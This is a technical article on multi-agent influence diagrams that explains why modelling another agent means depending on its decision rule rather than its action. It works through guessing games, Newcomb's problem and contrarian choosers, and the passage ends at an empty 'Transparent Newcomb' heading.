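# Modelling another agent in a multi-agent influence diagram: why the model must depend on the decision rule and not on the action

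## What a multi-agent influence diagram shows, and where decision rules enter it

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents a game as a directed graph. The nodes are chance events, the decisions of the players (called "agents") and their payoffs, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever directly depends on it. These diagrams help to work out how agents should act when each knows only part of the situation and the result for each depends on what the others do. Often one agent has to predict another. The person drawing the diagram must then choose whether the prediction depends on the other agent's action on that occasion or on its decision rule, which is the rule by which it picks its actions. The two options produce different graphs, and in some games one of them leaves no coherent model.

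Howard and Matheson set out the influence diagram in 1984 as a compact alternative to the decision tree for a single agent. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended it to several agents, creating the MAID, and published a journal version under the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). Their motive was largely computational. In one of their examples, landowners along a new road each decide what to build. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while the equivalent game tree grows exponentially because it branches at every decision and every piece of private information. Two decades later, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, made the addition that matters most for predicting other agents, which was to give each decision rule a node of its own. Liu, Wang and colleagues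 (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used MAIDs to design a way of steering a whole team of learning agents by guiding only one of them.

### Nodes, links and distributions

By convention, chance nodes are circles, decision nodes are squares and utility nodes are diamonds. Every decision node and utility node belongs to an agent, and an agent's total payoff is the sum of the values of its utility nodes. No arrow leaves a utility node.

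*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a hiring example with all three kinds of node. The worker's temperament, either hard-working or lazy, is a chance node. The worker knows their temperament and decides whether to go to university. A company's hiring algorithm receives the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. Each side has a utility node. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the value at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often drawn dotted, and means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it decides. Temperament therefore has a link to the university decision but none to the hiring decision, since the algorithm does not receive that information.

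Each chance node comes with a conditional distribution: for every combination of values its parents can take (the parents are the nodes with arrows into it), a probability for each of its own values. A utility node has one too, though a trivial one, since the parents' values fix the payoff exactly. A decision node has none until the agent supplies it. Once every agent has done so, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph of random variables whose joint distribution is a product with one factor per node:

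P(all values) = product over all nodes V of P(value of V | values of V's parents)

For this to be a probability distribution, the products for all possible combinations of values must add up to one. They always do in an acyclic graph, where no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. We can show this by listing the nodes with parents before children and summing over the last node first. Its probabilities add up to one whatever values the other nodes take, so its factor drops out of the product. Repeating this step for each earlier node leaves a total of one.

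A graph with a cycle has no such list. Suppose coin X copies coin Y while Y copies X. The product of their conditional probabilities is 1 for two heads and 1 for two tails, so the total is 2. If Y instead does the opposite of X while X still copies Y, the product is 0 for every combination, so no state of the two coins is possible. MIT's lecture notes *Directed Graphical Models* (2014) exclude cycles on the grounds that there is no consistent way to assign the conditional distributions. The Stanford course notes *Bayesian networks* make the weaker claim that the total may not be one. The weaker claim is the accurate one, since some conditional distributions are consistent around a cycle, for instance if X ignores Y. But the definition of a MAID that Hammond and colleagues use requires a proper joint distribution for any decision rules the agents might adopt, and an acyclic graph guarantees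 that.

### Actions and decision rules

An action is the value that a decision node takes on one occasion. A decision rule is a conditional distribution that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. Koller and Milch point out that a decision rule has the same form as the distribution at a chance node, so assigning one to a decision node turns that node into a chance node.

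The two come apart as soon as the agent observes anything. Suppose an agent sees a signal, heads or tails, and must then answer heads or tails. It has two actions and four deterministic rules:

| Decision rule | Action after seeing heads | Action after seeing tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always heads | heads | heads |
| Always tails | tails | tails |
| Copy | heads | tails |
| Oppose | tails | heads |

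An observer who sees this agent receive the signal heads and answer tails knows its action but not its decision rule. The rule could be "always tails" or "oppose", and the observer can only find out which by seeing how the agent answers when the signal is tails.

With m actions and k possible observations, an agent has m^k deterministic rules, so the number of rules quickly outgrows the number of actions as observations are added. In Koller and Milch's road game, if there are three types of building, most landowners face 27 distinct situations when they decide, so each has three actions but 3^27 deterministic rules, more than seven trillion. Rules can also be random. For the agent in the table, a random rule gives the probability of answering heads after seeing heads and the probability of answering heads after seeing tails. The four deterministic rules are the cases in which each probability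 is 0 or 1. An agent that makes several decisions needs a rule for each, and the set of these rules is called its policy or strategy.

### Three versions of a guessing game

In the guessing game, a guesser names heads or tails and a chooser picks heads or tails. The guesser wins 1 if the two match, and the chooser wins 1 if they differ. The loser gets nothing. The graph has four nodes: the guess G, the choice C, the guesser's payoff M (for "match") and the chooser's payoff N (for "no match"). Both payoffs depend on both moves, so in every version of the game arrows run from G and C to both M and N. The versions differ only in what each player knows.

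In the hidden-guess version, neither the chooser nor the guesser knows the other's move, so there is no arrow between G and C. Each agent has only two deterministic rules, "heads" and "tails", and the joint distribution over the moves is P(G) × P(C). Information links show what an agent knows when it decides, not the order in which the agents move. If the guesser seals the guess in an envelope an hour before the chooser picks, this is still the hidden-guess version, because the chooser does not know the guess.

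In the open-guess version, the chooser learns the guess before picking, which adds an information link from G to C. The guesser still has two deterministic rules, but the chooser now has all four in the table. The joint distribution of the moves is P(G) × P(C | G).

In the open-choice version, the guesser sees the choice before guessing, so the arrow is reversed and runs from C to G. The guesser now has four deterministic rules and the chooser has two. The joint distribution of the moves is P(C) × P(G | C).

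A MAID cannot contain both links, because they would form a cycle. Each player would have to see the other's move before making their own.

### Mechanism variables

None of these graphs includes the decision rule. The agent supplies it from outside the graph, so no arrow can begin or end at it. Yet one agent's decision rule can depend on another's. A guesser who learns that the chooser favours heads will probably change how they guess, and that change is a response to the chooser's rule, not to any single choice.

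Hammond and colleagues deal with this by giving each node an extra parent, a mechanism variable, whose value is the distribution that governs the node. They call the original nodes object-level variables. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses Ṽ for the mechanism variable of V, so for a decision D the value of D̃ is the decision rule. In the hidden-guess game, the value of G̃ is a single number, the probability of naming heads. In the open-guess game, the value of C̃ is a pair of numbers, one for each guess the chooser might see.

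A graph with these extra nodes is a mechanised graph. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, sort its arrows into three kinds. For the hidden-guess game, with each player doing as well as possible against the other, the arrows are these:

| Kind of arrow | Arrows | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object-level | G → M, G → N, C → M, C → N | Both moves determine both payoffs |
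| Functional | G̃ → G, C̃ → C, M̃ → M, Ñ → N | Each distribution governs its own node |
| Mechanism | M̃ → G̃, C̃ → G̃, Ñ → C̃, G̃ → C̃ | Each player's rule responds to that player's payoffs and to the other player's rule |

Suppose the organiser of the game changes M̃ so that a match on tails pays the guesser 5. A guesser who knows about the change may well adopt a different rule, and the arrow M̃ → G̃ in the bottom row represents this dependence. Ñ has no arrow to G̃ because a guesser who already knows the chooser's rule gains nothing from also knowing the chooser's payoffs. Other games and other assumptions about the agents give different arrows, and Koller and Milch's s-reachability is a graphical test for when one decision relies on the rule at another.

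The arrows C̃ → G̃ and G̃ → C̃ form a cycle. A cycle among object-level nodes would make the model invalid, because their conditional probabilities are multiplied together, but the model does not multiply probabilities around this cycle. In the 2023 framework, each decision-rule variable has a relation that lists the rules the agent might adopt, given the values of the other mechanism variables. An outcome of the game is a choice of rules that satisfies all the relations at once. A game may have one such outcome, many, or none, and each outcome yields an ordinary acyclic Bayesian network over the object-level nodes. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) also keep the object level acyclic and allow cycles among mechanisms, but they replace the relations with functions, so an agent adopts exactly one rule in each circumstance. They credit the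 statistician Philip Dawid with an early version from 2002, in which the mechanism nodes had no parents.

They also drop utility nodes and treat a payoff as a function of the other variables. They worry that two agents may want opposite things from the same quantity, in which case their utility nodes are related logically rather than causally. This happens in the guessing game, where N is always 1 minus M. Koller and Milch's utility nodes cause no problems there as long as nobody forces a change in one payoff and expects the other to change with it.

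Here, "mechanism" means the conditional distribution from observations to actions. It need not mean source code, the weights of a neural network or a train of thought. A look-up table and a person with a bag of dice have the same decision rule if, after any given observation, one takes each action as often as the other does. Kenton and colleagues describe measuring a decision rule by letting the agents play many times, waiting for any learning to settle, and recording what happens. In their example, a mouse on a strip of three squares goes left or right, ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right, and none of them describes the mouse's brain. Likewise, in the garden example in *Agency from a causal perspective*,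 by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, the mechanism node for a sprinkler is the owner's watering policy.

When the code matters, the modeller can add a node for it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code, and draw a common cause of the two decision rules to explain why the rules agree. Jørgensen and colleagues make somewhat finer distinctions than the others, because their mechanism variables take parameter settings as values. Two sets of network weights that produce the same behaviour would therefore be different values, even though they give the same decision rule.

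### Active paths

The graph alone is enough to tell when information about one variable could bear on another. A path is any sequence of neighbouring nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Given a set of variables whose values are known, the path is active if no node along it blocks it. A node can sit on a path in three ways, and the Stanford notes have an example of each:

- Chain, X → W → Y. The difficulty of an exam affects a student's grade, which affects the reference letter; once the grade is known, the difficulty says nothing more about the letter.
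- Fork, X ← W → Y. Intelligence affects both the grade and the score on an admissions test; once the intelligence is known, the grade says nothing more about the score.
- Collider, X → W ← Y. Rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn; if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained.

Knowing W blocks a chain or a fork through W. A collider at W blocks the path unless W or one of its descendants is known. A longer path is active only if no node along it blocks it.

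If there is no active path between two variables, they are independent given what is known. An active path allows dependence but doesn't guarantee it. In the hidden-guess game with fixed decision rules, G → M ← C is a collider, so the guess carries no information about the choice until somebody learns who won. That person can then work out the choice exactly from the guess. G → M is an active path, but if the chooser tosses a fair coin, the guesser wins half the time whatever the guess, so M is independent of G.

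Paths can also run through mechanism variables. In the open-guess game, the guesser's best rule depends on how the chooser will respond, so the mechanised graph contains the path C̃ → G̃ → G. The guess therefore depends on the chooser's decision rule through a path that does not include the chooser's action. Such a path distinguishes a model of a decision rule from a predictor of an action.

### Interventions and best responses

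An intervention replaces the distribution of one variable from outside and leaves the distributions of the others unchanged. The simplest kind fixes the variable at one value, which cuts the arrows into it. A softer kind gives the variable a new distribution, possibly with different parents. Interventions in the diagram predict what would really happen only if the arrows are causal, and the definition of a MAID does not require every arrow to be causal. Hammond and colleagues use the term "causal game" for a MAID that meets this requirement.

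Intervening on an object-level variable can have a very different effect from intervening on its mechanism variable. In a hiring game like the one above, suppose a job is worth 5 to the worker and a degree costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. If one worker is forced to attend university without the firm's knowledge, the intervention is on the object-level variable, and the firm keeps using its existing decision rule. If a lottery openly decides who attends, with even odds, the intervention is on the worker's decision rule, and the firm can adapt. A degree is then unrelated to temperament, and if half of all workers are hard-working, the firm does best to hire everyone. The worker can expect 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25.

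The same holds in the open-guess game. If someone forces the guess to be heads on one occasion, the chooser sees heads and follows the existing rule. But a chooser who knows that someone has set the guesser's rule to "always heads" can adopt a new rule.

What a rational chooser would then adopt is a best response: a decision rule that gives the agent at least as high an expected payoff as any other rule would, with every other rule and distribution held fixed. Writing π for a rule at decision D, and "rest" for the rules at all other decisions,

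π is a best response if E[payoff | π, rest] ≥ E[payoff | π′, rest] for every alternative rule π′.

In the hidden-guess game, suppose the chooser picks heads 70% of the time. A guesser who names heads with probability g has an expected payoff of 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g, so the best response is g = 1. If the chooser picks heads half the time, the expected payoff is 0.5 for any g, so every rule is a best response. Ties like this are the reason for using relations rather than functions between mechanism variables.

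Ties also arise because a best response is a whole decision rule, and parts of a rule may never be used. In the open-guess game, if the guesser always names heads, "always tails" and "oppose" both win every time, so both are best responses. They would lead to different choices only if the guesser named tails.

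## How to tell a model of a decision rule from a predictor of an action

Once a graph has a node for each decision rule, a prediction can depend on the rule. MacDermott and colleagues argue that accurate predictions depend on an agent's decision rule rather than on its decision, and that this dependence may be causal, logical or evidential. For instance, a predictor might have studied the agent's habits (causal), run a copy of the agent's program (logical), or learned a fact that is correlated with the agent's rule (evidential).

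The argument starts from agents that see the prediction before they act and can therefore make it false. The graph then has a cycle if the prediction depends on the action, but not if it depends on the decision rule, whatever the agent does with the prediction. Predicting what the agent would do after one particular observation also satisfies the principle that a model must depend on the rule, because the agent's response to that observation is part of the rule.

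### The path test

The principle gives a test on the mechanised graph. Let D be a decision, D̃ its decision rule and P a node that represents a prediction. A directed path follows the arrows.

- If some directed path runs from D̃ to P without passing through D, P models the agent deciding at D.
- If there are directed paths from D̃ to P but all of them pass through D, P only records or predicts the action.
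- If there is no directed path from D̃ to P, P responds to neither the rule nor the action, however often it matches the action.

MacDermott and colleagues state their principle in words, without proving a theorem about it or giving a path criterion, and there seems to be no published theorem or named criterion of this form elsewhere. The path test is therefore best treated as a restatement of the principle. It is slightly stricter, because a prediction whose dependence on the rule is only evidential satisfies the principle but fails the test.

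The test works only if the arrows are causal and P is a prediction, or a choice based on one. In the hidden-guess game, the guesser's payoff M passes the test because the path C̃ → G̃ → G → M runs from the chooser's rule to M without going through the choice, but a payoff is not a model of anyone. Second-hand predictions also pass. If a newspaper prints the guess, the printed guess is downstream of the chooser's rule too.

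### Three guessers with the same record

Suppose half of all choosers pick heads 70% of the time and the other half pick heads 30% of the time. Here are three guessers, each of whom is right 70% of the time:

- The observer looks at the choice through fogged glass, makes it out correctly 70% of the time, and names whatever they think they saw.
- The student knows the individual chooser's decision rule and names the side that the chooser favours.
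- The profiler knows only which town the chooser comes from. Everyone from the northern town picks heads 70% of the time and everyone from the southern town 30%, so the profiler names heads for northerners and tails for southerners.

The choice comes before the observer's guess and influences it, so an arrow from C to G is legitimate. The only directed path from C̃ to G is C̃ → C → G, and the guess is an imperfect record of the action.

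For the student, the path C̃ → G̃ → G does not pass through the choice, so the guess is a model of the chooser's rule. The arrow from C̃ goes to G̃ rather than straight to G because the definition that Kenton and colleagues use gives each object-level node exactly one mechanism parent. The meaning is the same, because if the distribution of G varies with C̃, so does the value of G̃.

A guesser who has watched the same chooser play a hundred earlier rounds can pass the test without any special access to the chooser's mind. The earlier choices are separate nodes from today's choice, C, so the path from the decision rule C̃ through them to the guess does not pass through C.

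For the profiler, the town influences both the chooser's rule and the guess, which makes the fork C̃ ← town → G. The guess and the rule are correlated, but no directed path leads from one to the other. The profiler has a model of northerners, though in everyday speech we might call it a model of the chooser. That model would not change if this particular northerner took up a new habit.

Whether two rules merely share a cause can depend on what the analyst means by changing one of them. For the prisoner's dilemma between agents with identical source code, MacDermott and colleagues draw a graph in which the two rules have a common cause. This is right if changing an agent's rule means changing how its own copy of the code compiles. If it means changing how the code compiles everywhere, the other agent's rule changes too, and their graph instead has an arrow from one rule to the other. Under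 the path test, only the second graph contains a model.

An analyst who has only records of guesses and choices cannot tell the observer, the student and the profiler apart, because for all three, heads and tails are equally common and the guess matches the choice with probability 0.7. A graph with an arrow from C to G would fit the records perfectly in each case, but for the student and the profiler the arrow would represent only the accuracy of the guesses. The quickest way to detect such an arrow is to check whether the guesser settles on a guess before the chooser picks, since the choice cannot then have caused the guess.

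### Two hypothetical changes

Timing does not tell the student from the profiler, since both can guess early. Two hypothetical changes separate all the cases:

1. Force the action and leave the rule alone.
2. Change the rule and force the action to stay the same.

If P changes in response to the first change, it depends on the action. If P changes in response to the second, it depends on the rule by a path that avoids the action. The second change leaves the action the same, so it can't affect P through D. A common cause can't explain the response either, because the change to the rule comes from outside.

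Both changes are well defined in a causal game. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, prove that four basic interventions are enough to build any other: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable and removing one. The second hypothetical change combines the first two. Their framework lets each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. Here, the guesser may learn of the chooser's new rule but must not learn that somebody is forcing the choice.

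In the table, the chooser is a northerner who picks heads 70% of the time and has picked heads this time. The first change forces the choice to be tails. The second gives the chooser a new rule of picking heads 10% of the time, but holds the choice at heads. Each percentage in the table is the chance that the guesser names heads.

| Guesser | Directed paths from C̃ to G | Before any change | Choice forced to tails | New rule, choice held at heads |
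| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer | C̃ → C → G | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Student | C̃ → G̃ → G | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Profiler | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student with a glimpse of the choice | C̃ → C → G and C̃ → G̃ → G | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Student or profiler, wrongly drawn with C → G | C̃ → C → G | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The student with a glimpse knows the rule and also sees the choice, correctly 80% of the time. If the chooser picks heads 70% of the time, the student guesses whatever the glimpse shows. Even a glimpse of tails is more likely to be correct (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) than mistaken (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). Under the new rule, which picks tails 90% of the time, the student always guesses tails, because a glimpse of heads is more likely to be mistaken (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) than correct (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The guess counts as a model under the path test because one path from the rule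 to the guess avoids the choice, even though another goes through it.

The last row gives the figures an analyst would calculate from the wrong graph. They match the observer's figures and are wrong for both the student and the profiler. Someone who used this graph to decide whether to interfere with the choice would expect the guess to change when it would not.

If P responds to the second change, there must be a path from the decision rule to P that avoids the action. If P does not respond, the evidence is weaker, because P may depend on the rule without responding to every change in it. For example, if the chooser's rule moves only from 70% heads to 60%, the student still names heads, although the guess depends on the rule. To rule out dependence, the analyst would have to consider every pair of rules and every action. There can also be ties, as when the new rule is to toss a fair coin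 and both guesses are equally good. Hammond and colleagues handle ties by giving a set of answers, one for each rational outcome of the game, and the analyst compares the sets before and after the change.

The published method most similar to the second change is the procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to find the arrows of a graph. To see whether an arrow runs from W to V, they fix every other variable, vary W, and check whether the distribution of V changes. This detects only direct effects. For the student, testing for an arrow from C̃ to G would mean fixing G̃, so the guess would no longer respond to the chooser's rule. The procedure would instead find C̃ → G̃ and G̃ → G separately. The second change fixes only the action, so it detects the effect of C̃ on G through G̃.

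### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the predictor doesn't have to want anything, unlike the guesser in the guessing game, who wants to win. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-box") or only the opaque one ("one-box"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases puts the million in the opaque box if and only if they predict that the agent will one-box.

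MacDermott and colleagues draw this problem in three ways. In each graph, the decision D and the prediction P both have arrows to the payoff U. The graphs differ in how they connect the decision to the prediction:

| Graph | Connection between D and P | What happens to P if someone forces D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bayesian network | D → P | The graph has no causal meaning, so it gives no answer |
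| Causal network | D ← predisposition → P | P stays the same |
| Mechanised graph | D ← D̃ → P̃ → P | P stays the same |

The arrow D → P in the plain Bayesian network is suspect. It represents the predictor's 99% accuracy, but it cannot be causal because the prediction comes before the action. The reversed arrow would not be causal either, since the agent doesn't see the prediction and would decide the same way if it were different. If an analyst added D̃ to this graph and applied the path test, the only path from D̃ to P would be D̃ → D → P, and the analyst would classify the predictor as an observer of an action that has not happened yet.

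Every arrow in the causal network is causal, but "predisposition" is ambiguous. If it means the agent's decision rule, the predictor is like the student. If it means a trait that influences both the rule and the prediction, such as a cautious temperament, the predictor is like the profiler. The mechanised graph removes the ambiguity by giving the rule its own node. Since the path D̃ → P̃ → P does not pass through D, the predictor has a model of the agent's rule.

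The agent observes nothing relevant before deciding, so it has only two deterministic rules, "one-box" and "two-box", and it is easy to confuse them with the two actions. The hypothetical changes pull them apart. Suppose the predictor identifies the agent's rule correctly 99% of the time, and somebody may force the agent's hand after the predictor has filled the boxes. The expected payoffs are:

| Agent's rule | Action | Expected payoff |
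| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box, by force | $991,000 |
| Two-box | One-box, by force | $10,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

Taking the second box adds $1,000 if the rule is held fixed, and having the one-boxing rule adds $980,000 if the action is held fixed. Decision theories disagree about which rows to compare, so the graph does not determine what the agent ought to do. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the rule, so it compares $990,000 with $11,000 and recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory considers the effect of forcing the action, so it compares rows with the same rule and recommends two-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues' version of functional decision theory considers the effect of changing the rule and also recommends one-boxing.

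The graph assumes that the agent's thinking after the boxes are filled cannot affect the prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) requires ample time for thought after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction. The agent's deliberation can influence the prediction while the predictor is still watching, even though its eventual action cannot.

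The same dependence can be expressed without a graph. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes "dependants" in its definition of a decision problem. These are parts of the environment, possibly other agents, whose policies depend on the agent's. If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant j has the policy πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀). Fⱼ plays the same role as the arrow D̃ → P̃, since its input is a policy, not an action.

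### Changing the agent's decision theory

A predictor's past accuracy does not show how accurate it would be if people began to decide differently. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) examines this question for Newcomb's problem, using a causal model with one node for the agent's decision theory and another for background factors such as age, sex and education. The background factors may influence the agent's decision theory, the action and the prediction. The model has no arrow from the action to the prediction, because the prediction comes first.

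The important arrow runs from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. It belongs in the graph if the predictor can detect things that the theory influences, and Sjölander suggests eye movements, body language and neural activity. Suppose a policymaker changes everyone's decision theory, perhaps through education. With the arrow, the predictor can adapt and may stay accurate, but without it the predictions stay the same while people's actions change. For example, suppose 80% of a population one-boxes and the predictor uses people's backgrounds to predict every choice correctly. If a course in decision theory turned them all into two-boxers, the predictor's accuracy would fall from 100% to 20%, because, like the profiler, it relied on a correlation that the intervention broke.

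Sjölander also works out how strong the arrow has to be to affect which theory pays best. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and let q be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. People who follow causal decision theory two-box and receive x + z(1 − q) on average. People who follow evidential decision theory one-box, provided the predictor is accurate enough, and receive z(1 − q). The value of q may differ between the two groups. If Δ is the amount by which it is higher under causal decision theory, that theory pays better when

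x − zΔ > 0, or Δ < x/z.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. So if switching everyone from evidential to causal decision theory makes the predictor even 0.2 percentage points more likely to expect two-boxing, causal decision theory pays less. This assumes that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct.

Sjölander's decision-theory node differs from MacDermott and colleagues' decision-rule variable, to which he compares it. In his model, the action also depends on the agent's beliefs and background, so two agents with the same theory can follow different rules. Two theories can also produce the same rule. For example, causal decision theory and his own proposal, "personal decision theory", both lead to two-boxing. A predictor might find followers of one theory easier to predict than followers of the other, and would then respond to a change of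 theory that did not change the rule. Sjölander rules this out by assuming that theories which always lead to the same action also lead to the same predictions. His result is good support for the second hypothetical change under that assumption, but otherwise a predictor could respond to the agent's theory without modelling its rule.

### From a single decision to a MAID

MacDermott and colleagues consider only problems with one decision. They warn that their models are *not* influence diagrams, because they assume a probability distribution over the decision.

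An arrow from D to P is a much stronger claim in a MAID than in a model where the distribution of D is given. A MAID leaves that distribution open, so the arrow has to hold for every decision rule the agent might adopt, rather than only fit the observed frequencies. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem decides by tossing a fair coin. If P depends on D with 99% accuracy, the predictor is still right 99% of the time, so it must foresee how the coin lands. A predictor that knows only the rule does no better than chance. More generally, if the prediction depends only on the rule, then it is independent of the action given the rule. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, such a predictor is right with probability at most the larger of p and 1 − p.

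MacDermott and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by considering only deterministic rules. They suggest representing a random rule as a deterministic response to a random signal that the agent observes. The limit then depends on whether the predictor also observes the signal. If it does, it can predict the action perfectly from the rule and the signal, with no arrow from D to P.

A second difficulty is that the usual definition of a mechanised MAID cannot represent Newcomb's predictor. In Hammond and colleagues' definition, arrows between mechanism variables can end only at decision rules. A predictor with no goals is a chance node, so the definition rules out the arrow D̃ → P̃.

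One solution is to make the predictor an agent, with a utility node that equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. P̃ is then a decision rule, and D̃ → P̃ is an ordinary arrow between the rules of two agents. But a predictor that best responds to a known deterministic rule is always right. To lower its accuracy to 99%, the modeller can add a chance node that reverses the prediction with probability 1% before anyone fills the box.

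The other solution is to adopt a broader definition, like that of Jørgensen and colleagues, in which every mechanism can be a function of the others, including the mechanism of a chance node. The predictor can then respond to the agent's rule without having any goals, but the modeller must specify how it responds because no best-response condition determines this. The path D̃ → P̃ → P avoids D under either solution, so the path test gives the same result.

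When a MAID contains several decisions, the test applies to each one separately. Suppose the chooser picks twice, and the guesser sees the first choice and knows the chooser's rule for the second. If the first rule influences the guess only through the choice the guesser sees, the guess is a record of the first action and a model of the second rule.

With several agents, a path can also go through a third agent's rule. For example, a bookmaker might know nothing about the chooser but know how the guesser plays, and set odds accordingly. The guesser's rule responds to the chooser's, so there is a path from the chooser's rule to the odds that avoids the choice. To test whether the bookmaker has their own model of the chooser, the analyst should repeat the second hypothetical change with the guesser's rule held fixed. In this example, the odds would then stay the same.

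## What goes wrong when the predicted agent can see the prediction and act against it

In Newcomb's problem, the agent decides without seeing the prediction. An arrow from the action to the prediction is misleading there, but the graph stays acyclic. If the agent sees the prediction before acting, the graph also has an arrow from the prediction to the action, and the two arrows form a cycle. Redrawing the graph is not enough to fix this, because some decision rules make it impossible for the predictor to be as accurate as the model assumes.

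### How the cycle arises

In the open-guess version of the guessing game, an information link runs from the guess G to the choice C. Suppose an analyst models a guesser who is right 99% of the time by making G match C with probability 0.99, whether C is heads or tails. This requires an arrow from C to G, which creates the cycle G → C → G. The same happens with any decision D and prediction P when the agent can see the prediction. Modelling the predictor's accuracy this way requires D → P, and letting the agent see the prediction requires P → D.

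Removing either arrow breaks the cycle but changes the game. Without G → C, the chooser cannot respond to the guess, so the game becomes the hidden-guess version. Removing C → G instead leaves the guesser's accuracy out of the model. Adding a node between the two, such as a spy who reports the choice to the guesser, lengthens the cycle but doesn't remove it.

The acyclic graph G → C, from the guess to the choice, cannot give the guesser a fixed accuracy, because a MAID leaves the chooser's decision rule open. The graph can fit the records of any one chooser, since we can write any joint distribution of two variables as P(G) × P(C | G). If a chooser repeats the guess 99% of the time, for example, the graph fits the records perfectly and the guesser is right 99% of the time. But that accuracy comes from the chooser's rule, and it may disappear when the chooser adopts another one.

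### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the guess always equals the choice. For each of the chooser's four deterministic rules, we can then look for outcomes in which the rule, given the guess, gives a choice that matches it.

| Chooser's rule | Outcomes that satisfy both conditions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always heads | Guess heads, choice heads | 1 |
| Always tails | Guess tails, choice tails | 1 |
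| Copy | Both heads, or both tails | 2 |
| Oppose | None | 0 |

Only the constant rules lead to a definite outcome. If the agent copies the prediction, the assumptions don't determine which of the two outcomes occurs. If the agent follows "Oppose", doing the opposite of whatever prediction it sees, no outcome is consistent with the assumptions.

A modeller has to take the contrarian rule seriously because it wins the open-guess game every time, so a rational chooser would adopt it. Following the rule also takes little intelligence. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) discusses a machine that acts against any prediction it receives, and argues that it is easy to show such a machine is physically possible. One example is a lamp that turns off when someone types "on" and turns on when someone types "off".

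### A predictor who is right 99% of the time

Allowing for occasional mistakes does not help. Suppose we require the guesser to be right in only 99% of the cases where the chooser picks heads and 99% of the cases where the chooser picks tails. A contrarian chooser always picks the opposite of the guess, so the guesser is never right, however often they guess each side.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that this contradiction does not depend on causation. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the arrow D → P can represent a correlation, but here that correlation is impossible. No joint distribution satisfies both the 99% accuracy, which specifies how guesses are distributed given choices, and the contrarian rule, which specifies how choices are distributed given guesses.

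Multiplying the two conditional probabilities and summing the products over all four combinations of guess and choice gives 1 for each constant rule, 1.98 for the copying rule and 0.02 for the contrarian rule. Dividing the products by their total makes them sum to 1, but for the copying and contrarian rules it also changes the guesser's accuracy from the assumed 99%. Under the contrarian rule, each of the two mismatches then has probability one half, so the guesser is always wrong. Under the copying rule, the guesser is always right.

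Most random rules have the same problem. Let x be the probability that the chooser picks heads after hearing heads, and y the probability that they pick heads after hearing tails. In any joint distribution that gives all four combinations some probability, we can calculate the quantity

P(both heads) × P(both tails) ÷ [P(guess heads, choice tails) × P(guess tails, choice heads)]

from either set of conditional probabilities, and the answers must agree. The guesser's accuracy gives (0.99/0.01)², or 9,801. The chooser's rule gives x(1 − y) / [y(1 − x)]. The two are equal if x is 0.99 and y is 0.01, so that the chooser nearly always repeats the guess. But a chooser who ignores the guess and tosses a fair coin gives a value of 1, which contradicts the stated accuracy even though this chooser isn't trying to prove anyone wrong.

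### Letting the prediction depend on the rule

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the prediction depend on the decision rule. In the guessing game, this gives the path C̃ → G̃ → G → C, together with the usual arrow C̃ → C. No arrow leads from the choice back to the guess, so the object-level graph is acyclic, and the guess passes the path test because C̃ → G̃ → G avoids C. For any given rule, the joint distribution is

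P(guess, choice | rule) = P(guess | rule) × P(choice | guess, rule)

The second factor is the chooser's rule, and the first can be any distribution. An analyst can suppose, for example, that the guesser names heads 30% of the time against contrarian choosers. The model then has a valid joint distribution, in which the guesser loses every round.

This makes the model coherent, but it doesn't make the guesser successful. If the guesser names heads with probability g, the guess matches the choice with probability

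gx + (1 − g)(1 − y)

This is an average of x and 1 − y, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Suppose the chooser picks heads 20% of the time after hearing heads and 60% of the time after hearing tails. A guesser who knows this rule does best by saying "tails", which is right 40% of the time. If the chooser is fully contrarian, x and 1 − y are both 0, so even a guesser who knows the rule is always wrong.

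However, someone who knows the chooser's rule can still predict what the chooser would do after a particular observation. A contrarian chooser would pick tails after hearing heads, and heads after hearing tails. Both predictions are correct because each describes one entry in the rule, and the rule stays the same whatever the guesser announces. Neither is a prediction of what the chooser will do on this occasion, which depends on what the chooser hears.

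### Transparent Newcomb

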